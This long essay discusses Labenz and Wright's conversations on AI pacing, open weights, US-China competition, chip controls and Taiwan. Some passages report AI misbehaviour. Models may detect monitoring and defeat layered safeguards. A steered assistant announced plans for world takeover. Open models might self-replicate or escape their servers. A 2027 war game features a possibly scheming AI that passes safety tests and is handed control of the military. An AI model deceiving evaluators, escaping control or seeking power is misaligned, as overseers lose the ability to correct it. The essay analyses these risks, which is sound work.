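Labenz had called himself an "adoption accelerationist, hyperscaling pauser". He wanted people to get much more from existing models and companies to be more careful about building far larger ones. He told Wright in March that anyone with a right to an attorney should probably also have a right to GPT-4. His favourite example in August was a Google system that diagnosed patients through a text conversation and was more accurate than human doctors in a controlled comparison. Google still didn't think the system was ready for release. Labenz wanted to see it finished, but he was wary of a "trillion dollar training run" because nobody knew what it would produce.

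Labenz also thought adoption had to start small. Wright hoped that AI might one day settle border disputes, since it could judge a case without knowing which countries were involved. Labenz suggested starting with disputes between homeowners and contractors, who were unlikely to turn violent over a bad ruling. Wright said, only half joking, that there wasn't time, and compared humanity to a 13-year-old boy with the keys to a car.

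Labenz's caution about larger models came from his view of alignment research. He said there were no techniques that people really expected to control much more powerful systems, and that the leaders of the main companies would say the same. Very few researchers had a proposal they believed would solve the problem. OpenAI had given its "superalignment" team four years to find a solution, but disbanded it in May 2024, the same week that Labenz reissued the March conversation.

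He therefore expected developers to rely on defence in depth, using several imperfect safeguards together in the hope that one catches what another misses. He thought this could plausibly work if abilities didn't advance too fast. How much protection the layers give depends on whether they fail separately. For illustration, if three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, together they miss one in a thousand. But if the same trick defeats all three, they are no better than one. Safeguards failing together is a real problem with a model that can work out when someone is watching it.

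By August 2024 Labenz wasn't calling for a pause. Since he first gave himself the label, the main developers had adopted scaling policies, which are written commitments to test for dangerous abilities during development and to meet safety conditions before building larger models. Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind had something similar. Labenz was most concerned about a model that could leave its server and survive elsewhere, and Anthropic was already testing for this. Researchers could also monitor some internal features associated with deception, though not perfectly.

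He thought these measures were good enough for GPT-5, which he expected to stay in the "sweet spot" where a model is useful without being very dangerous. He would reconsider after that, and could imagine supporting a pause if GPT-5 proved so powerful that the existing safeguards seemed inadequate for another tenfold increase. This left a lot to the judgement of the developers, who write and can revise their own policies. Labenz saw the promise of revision as a strength, but a company under pressure from competitors could also use it to relax the rules.

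### Calls for a pause after GPT-5

GPT-5, released in 2025, was hardly the leap that Labenz had said might change his mind. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*, he said he believed the singularity was near and still considered the existential risks serious, but he had become slightly more optimistic about making AI "robustly good". He still put his hopes in defence in depth, and thought cooperation between people might matter more than technical control alone.

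Wright moved further towards stopping AI development. In August 2024 he said that slower AI progress "may be a feature, not a bug". By February 2026 he was arguing on his podcast for slowing development, according to Bloggingheads.tv. In July he asked Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US whether an open letter on "pacing" AI had asked for too little, according to the episode notes in NonZero Newsletter (2026). On 20 November 2026 Wright published "It's Time to Start Governing AI", which called for a national pause and said that the arguments against one "don't hold water".

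By then some people building AI also wanted to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint across the industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defined pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. This is close to what Labenz meant by his label in 2024.

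Amodei rejected a stronger measure, a pause, as "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He argued that authoritarian states mustn't build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thought making superintelligent AI safe would require many years of slower progress. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

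A pause by one country or company is easier to defend if it is temporary or conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed that a company stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody followed. This limits the company's losses, but also the safety gained if its rivals carry on. Labenz's position avoids some of the downside of a pause because the public keeps the benefits of existing models. But someone still has to decide when the next model is too large, and he had no precise rule for that.

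### Should companies release their weights?

Open weights make any such limit harder to enforce. Wright pointed out in August 2024 that Meta had just released a model about as powerful as those of its leading competitors. The other companies could have "their little rules", he said, but anyone could now download a comparable model. In March he had made the related point that even if alignment works, someone in a world of open models may choose not to use it.

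Labenz added that people can remove a released model's safeguards without meaning to, because further training for an ordinary purpose can wipe out its refusals of dangerous requests. Access to the weights also makes deliberate changes easier. He described work by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and others, who found internal patterns for concepts such as morality and power. When they added the power pattern and subtracted the morality pattern, a normally mild assistant announced plans to take over the world. Researchers can use the same method to make a model safer, and swapping addition and subtraction can reverse the effect.

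Labenz's more speculative worry was that AI might evolve. He wondered whether people might modify open models until some could survive and reproduce on their own. He doubted that Meta's Llama 3 could do this but wouldn't rule it out. Researchers at Google had found that self-copying programs could arise from random noise in a very simple digital environment. This is only weak evidence for the danger, because copying a few symbols in a simulation is far easier than finding the computers and electricity to run a large model.

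Still, Labenz thought the release of the Llama models had been good so far, and he said most of the AI safety community had come to agree. Researchers outside the big companies had struggled to get access to advanced models, and now they could examine one in detail. Llama's release had also followed a period of structured access to similarly powerful models, whose developers first let a limited group use them, then offered them to the public through a controlled interface. By the time Meta released Llama's weights, people had spent months looking for problems. Labenz wanted later generations of models to be released in the same sequence, and guessed that Meta would follow it if its own model were ever the most advanced.

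The sequence reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Testers using a controlled interface can miss what a model will do after someone has retrained it, and a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

Labenz used this last point to argue for releasing models. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, and he doubted that China would believe an American promise to share the benefits of AI later. But China could build on a released model, and nobody could take it away. He called this a "very nice olive branch". Wright opposed hostility to China but was puzzled that American hawks weren't complaining. He asked what the point of the chip restrictions was if companies used the best chips to train models and then gave the models away.

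The gift is credible because it can't be revoked, but that also means a mistake would be permanent. Under Labenz's proposal for structured access, China would also receive each model only after American companies had used it for some time, which might ease its fear of having nothing but not its fear of falling behind. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, an interview on the Foreign Affairs podcast, Sebastian Mallaby suggested that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilising, since the only country to have dropped atomic bombs did so when no other country had them. The comparison works less well for open weights, because they are available to criminals and small groups as well as to governments that fear retaliation.

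By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and American companies were adopting them because they were cheap, capable and easy to customise. This weakens Labenz's argument for releasing American weights, because China no longer needs them to have a capable model that nobody can take away.

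## Can the United States and China avoid an AI arms race?

In August 2024, Labenz had hoped that open weights might reassure China. By November, American AI companies were moving closer to the US military. Anthropic and Meta had decided to do business with it using their language models, and the defence contractor Palantir was also involved. Wright wrote about this in a newsletter essay, "AI Surrenders to the Military-Industrial Complex", and invited Labenz back to discuss it.

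Wright grew up in a military family and said he understood why countries need armed forces. He was more interested in why the news about Anthropic had surprised people. He suspected they had assumed that a company so cautious about AI would be dovish in general. He told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that they should have known better, because Amodei had recently published an essay saying he wanted democracies to use AI to gain an advantage over authoritarian rivals.

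Anthropic later won a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The Decoder. By February 2026 it was also seeking assurances that Claude wouldn't be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, UnHerd (2026) reported. The company was trying both to help the military stay ahead and to limit how it used AI, which is roughly what Amodei had argued for.

### The argument for staying ahead

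Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, saw no reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself, since it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. His "current guess" at the best response was an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build larger models quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until it made sense for them to "give up competing with democracies" and accept the same bargain.

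Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a longer and more alarming case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Panda vs. Eagle* notes that Ivanka Trump reshared the series. He started with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers but had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligent AI to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the coalition's was, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because swarms of tiny drones could find and disable those weapons. People in AI circles call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

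He also thought a lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to work on alignment and still be in front, which a country two months ahead wouldn't risk. He considered a treaty unrealistic because a country could gain too much by breaking it. When the superpowers reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI is enough for dominance, a country could achieve it by cheating.

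Both arguments depend on the lead quickly growing much larger. Labenz read Amodei as expecting a somewhat slower takeoff than Aschenbrenner did, because even a brilliant AI researcher needs time and chips to run experiments. At the Curve, Labenz found no consensus that a fast takeoff would happen, though nearly everyone took the possibility seriously.

### What would China be agreeing to?

Labenz called the plan "an offer they can't refuse" and complained that nobody had specified the terms. Wright asked whether China would still be allowed to compete economically. Labenz's complaint is fair to Amodei, who doesn't explain what giving up competition would involve. It is less fair to Aschenbrenner, who proposed that America share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for common safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous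 AI.

But the two plans conflict over whether the Communist Party stays in power, which is probably what matters most to Beijing. Amodei wanted the coalition to promote democracy. He also imagined everyone carrying an AI that no dictator could block and that could help them organise against one. A Chinese leader who read this would have good reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's promise.

Wright doubted that America could carry out such a plan. The country can change presidents every four years, and he couldn't see it spending years making China hate it and then announcing at the critical moment that "we're nice guys". He also questioned the assumption that China wants other countries to copy its political system. He thought China wants trade and friendly votes in international institutions, and will do business with almost any government. He accepted that China had pressed Hollywood studios over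 maps of disputed seas, but thought this had other explanations.

Aschenbrenner admitted that he didn't know the Party's intentions. He feared what it might do with powers no government has ever had, and China's past behaviour is limited evidence about that. Wright's point is stronger against people who treat it as an established fact that China wants to dominate the world.

Labenz worried about how all this looked from China. Trump had said in print that America must win an AI arms race. Altman had once said that companies shouldn't base decisions about AI on what China might do, but by 2024 he was presenting the future as a choice between AI with Western values and AI with autocratic ones. Wright wasn't surprised, since a company that wants subsidies and permission to build power stations gains from fear of China. Labenz had similarly heard that the surest way to pass a policy in Washington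 was to present it as a way to get ahead of China. Miles Brundage, who had just left a senior policy job at OpenAI, wanted the West to find ways to show China that Western AI was benign. Labenz agreed, but said this would be much easier "if it actually were benign".

Even so, Labenz had the impression that large majorities of both the AI safety people and the national security people at the Curve supported the chip controls. A former national security official gave a talk there about building up America's lead and holding China back. When Labenz asked him how China would respond, the official said he didn't have a good answer and that his best hope was for Trump to make a deal.

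### Taiwan before and after the chip controls

Wright had a more specific objection to the controls, and was frustrated that hardly anyone in foreign policy discussed it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. A war over Taiwan would probably disable its factories whoever won. America could bomb them if it were losing, and the Dutch company ASML, which supplies their most advanced machines, could stop supporting them. Until a few years earlier, both China and the West had received TSMC's best chips, so both had a reason to avoid war.

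| If war destroys the factories | Before the chip controls | With the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| China loses | Its supply of advanced AI chips | Little that the controls haven't already taken away |
| The United States loses | Its supply of advanced AI chips | Its supply of advanced AI chips |
| Effect on the AI race | Sets both countries back | Sets mainly the United States back |

Suppose China puts the value of taking Taiwan at 50, the costs of sanctions and fighting at 100, and its supply of advanced chips at 30. Before the controls, an invasion would leave it 80 worse off, because it would also lose the chips. With the controls, it would already have lost them, so an invasion would leave it only 50 worse off. It still wouldn't invade, but the deterrent would be weaker.

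Wright said nobody could argue with the game theory, and he is right about the direction of the effect if nothing else changes. He was careful not to claim that an invasion would follow. China would face heavy sanctions when its economy was already in trouble, and Labenz added that Taiwan makes many of the ordinary chips used in cars and other goods. China also still had some access to advanced chips, because some arrived through a black market and Chinese companies could rent computing power in places such as Singapore. Wright identified a real drawback of the controls, but to show that they were a mistake, he would also have to weigh it against any benefit of slowing China down.

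If Chinese leaders expected AGI soon, though, they might see a large benefit in stopping America's progress, say 60, which would leave China 10 better off after an invasion. Labenz relayed a question from Zvi Mowshowitz, who asked why TSMC was still there if Beijing believed what American AI leaders believe about AGI. China wouldn't even need to conquer Taiwan, because the factories are so delicate that a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Mowshowitz concluded that Chinese leaders didn't yet believe it in their gut. Labenz added that they might act differently if they came to believe it.

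The factories' survival is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders think. They could expect AGI soon and still hold back because they fear nuclear war or expect to catch up. But Aschenbrenner was worried about Taiwan too. He noted that many people put both AGI and a possible invasion around 2027, and asked readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960.

### The war game at the Curve

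Labenz had just played through a war of this kind in a four-hour exercise that Daniel Kokotajlo helped to organise. It was set in 2027. At the start of that year, an AI could do most office jobs, though not very well. It then started improving itself, and by December it was more powerful than any human. OpenAI had built it and kept it secret from the public. China had similar technology but fewer chips, and stayed slightly behind throughout.

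One player was the president of the United States, and others represented Congress, OpenAI and its American rivals. Labenz played the safety teams, the public and the press. The organisers asked the players to do what these people would really do, regardless of their own preferences. At the start, the player in charge of the AIs secretly rolled dice to determine whether the AIs were benevolent or scheming to take over. The others could question him but couldn't see the result.

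The AI passed Labenz's safety tests, but the transcripts contained some odd behaviour that nobody could explain. Labenz decided that no tests he could run in the time available would convince him, because a deceptive AI would pass them too. He demanded speed limits on the AI's development and threatened to go to Congress if OpenAI refused. The OpenAI player refused because China might catch up.

In Labenz's scenario, the safety teams then split. Some stay because the tests are passing, and the rest leave to blow the whistle. Congress sets up a committee that does very little. The public holds mass protests and extremists bomb data centres, but the race continues.

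China's leaders saw that they would soon have no options left, and war broke out over Taiwan. Labenz compared their position to Japan's when America cut off its oil. The players settled major events by each estimating the chance of an outcome, averaging the estimates and rolling dice. They gave America between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of winning. The two sides sank ships, and Taiwan's chip factories stopped working. The AI told the president that it would win the war if he gave it control of the military. He felt he had no choice but to agree, and the AI won decisively. China still had its nuclear weapons but accepted a peace that let it save face. The players found out only after this that the AI was benevolent.

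A single game can't show how likely any of this is. The organisers had decided that takeoff would be fast and that China would be behind, and the dice reflected the players' guesses. Four hours also left little time for the slow diplomacy that might prevent a war. With a different roll at the start, the president would have handed the military to an AI with the goal of taking over.

An exercise like this can find weak points in a plan. Aschenbrenner's deal depends on China knowing, before any fighting starts, that it will lose. In the game, even the players gave America roughly even odds when the war began, and China learned only by fighting that it was beaten. The war also happened even though the AI was on humanity's side, so the game separates the problem of aligning AI from the problem of preventing war, which people often treat as one.

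### What would they do instead?

Wright wanted to improve relations with China before working out the details of an AI agreement. America would stop lecturing China about human rights and stop imposing sanctions that, in his view, mostly hurt the people they were meant to help. He called the treatment of the Uighurs horrible, but thought America had no leverage over it. The two presidents would then reach an understanding on Taiwan. China would promise not to invade or stage threatening military displays for the rest of the American president's term. America would stop sending Taiwan weapons, and the American president would do what he could to prevent visits like the one Nancy Pelosi made as speaker of the House.

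Wright thought that if the two governments had less to fear from each other, they might eventually allow inspectors into data centres and exchange reliable information about their AI work. He pointed out that Americans could easily imagine such an arrangement with Britain.

But his own criticism of American foreign policy also applies to this plan. A new president could abandon the promise on Taiwan, just as one could abandon Amodei's strategy, and China would know that. Taiwan would meanwhile have gone several years without new American weapons. Wright replied that there was little to lose by trying. If China said no, "fine. You tried."

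Labenz imagined a research site on a Pacific island under "joint custody", with its own nuclear reactor and data centre and no internet connection. Researchers from both countries would study AI safety there, and neither side could seize the site without destroying it. He wanted researchers to create enough urgency for the project by producing "scary demos", demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour vivid enough to alarm the public and perhaps the Chinese government.

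He admitted that verification was the hard part. Nobody can tell from the outside what a data centre is computing, so each country could join the island project and still suspect the other of racing ahead at home. Mowshowitz's question about TSMC suggests another difficulty. A demonstration that convinces Beijing that AI is dangerous may also convince it that AI is powerful, and make it more afraid of falling behind.

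Labenz also wanted more contact between ordinary people, for example through sister cities, and opposed banning TikTok. He acknowledged that close ties between scientists across Europe had not prevented the First World War. Biden and Xi had already made one modest agreement, a joint statement that they would keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command, which Labenz welcomed as "the absolute minimum".

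### DeepSeek, chips and the 2026 summit

When Wright and Labenz spoke in November 2024, there was already evidence that an American lead might be hard to keep. OpenAI had announced o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers and hides most of that reasoning. About nine weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model that showed its reasoning to users. Wright asked whether OpenAI should tighten its security. Labenz couldn't rule out theft, but he thought it more likely that DeepSeek's researchers were simply good. There had been rumours of a reasoning breakthrough at OpenAI for a year, and knowing that something is possible helps researchers a great deal.

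He still thought o1 was clearly better, so DeepSeek hadn't fully caught up. But nine weeks is about as long as the two-month lead that Aschenbrenner said would leave no margin for safety.

Computing power might be a more lasting American advantage, but Aschenbrenner didn't count on it. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was only two to three times worse value for money than an equivalent chip from the American company Nvidia. He expected electricity to limit the largest AI projects more than chips would, and thought China could outbuild America.

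Anthropic disagreed in a May 2026 policy paper, summarised by gu-log (2026), saying that Chinese developers had the talent, energy and data they needed but not enough advanced chips. If so, chip controls are working, though Anthropic is not a neutral judge of them, and this doesn't answer Wright's objection about Taiwan. The company also said Chinese developers could get round the shortage with smuggled chips, data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic thought closing these loopholes could put America and its allies 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, chip controls alone won't preserve the lead.

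The United States has also made Amodei's plan less credible. In June 2026 the White House barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own noncitizen employees, from using the company's latest models, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026). Amodei's coalition was supposed to attract other countries by sharing the benefits of AI, but they have less reason to join if Washington can cut off their access over a weekend.

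Trump and Xi did begin to talk about AI. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), which found few other breakthroughs. Xi said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. In China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent AI misuse, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

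An incident channel requires little trust, because neither government wants to mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. Inspections require far more trust, and the reports of the summit don't mention any.

### The June 2026 conversation

Labenz had raised the subject again in June, three months before the summit, when they discussed *The God Test* on The Cognitive Revolution. He asked what Wright would do about China if he were president, and Wright said he would begin by making Americans understand how Chinese people see them. Americans think of the chip controls as defensive, he said, but many Chinese people believe America just wants to keep their country down. He mentioned a report that American agencies had hidden listening devices in a plane Boeing supplied for China's leader. Wright thought the story was true but wasn't certain. His point was that everyone in China knew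 the story, while Labenz had never heard it.

Wright had also developed the idea of "organic transparency", which is that when business people, scientists and performers from two countries mix constantly, each country learns a lot about the other without sending inspectors. He thought this was one reason America had never worried much about secret plots in France or Britain during the Cold War. Such contact might well help people notice a change of mood or a large national project, but it would be much less useful for detecting a training run that only a few people knew about.

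Labenz kept returning to this problem and described technical work on it. Some researchers want chips to report where they are and whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an existing one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving people free to use existing safe applications. An agreement like this would need some form of such reporting.

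Labenz also presented Anthropic's case for racing as strongly as he could. The argument is that alignment may be too hard to solve without help from very powerful AI, and that whoever is ahead during the critical period when machines overtake people can use that lead to be careful. He thought people at Anthropic expected to have perhaps three to six months for this, in 2028 or 2029, and he didn't like the odds.

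Wright replied that the race could provoke the war it was supposed to prevent. He cited *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which pointed out that a country about to lose the race has a strong incentive to sabotage the leader, by cyberattack or by bombing its data centres. A headlong race could also throw America into disorder, which Wright thought was the most likely way for authoritarians to take over from within. He accepted that his own plan also left little room for error, but said that with so delicate a task it made more sense to slow down and have longer to think.

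Anthropic had just suggested in a paper on self-improving AI that a slowdown might one day be necessary, and that people should start studying how to arrange one. Wright gave the company credit but was amazed that this work was only starting now. Labenz said people had been working on the question for years, though hopes of government support had faded after Trump won the 2024 election. He complained that people at Anthropic were fatalistic about self-improving AI and showed little interest in any other path. He agreed that somebody would have built powerful AI eventually, but said it was "not a law of nature" that the world should spend a trillion dollars getting there so soon.
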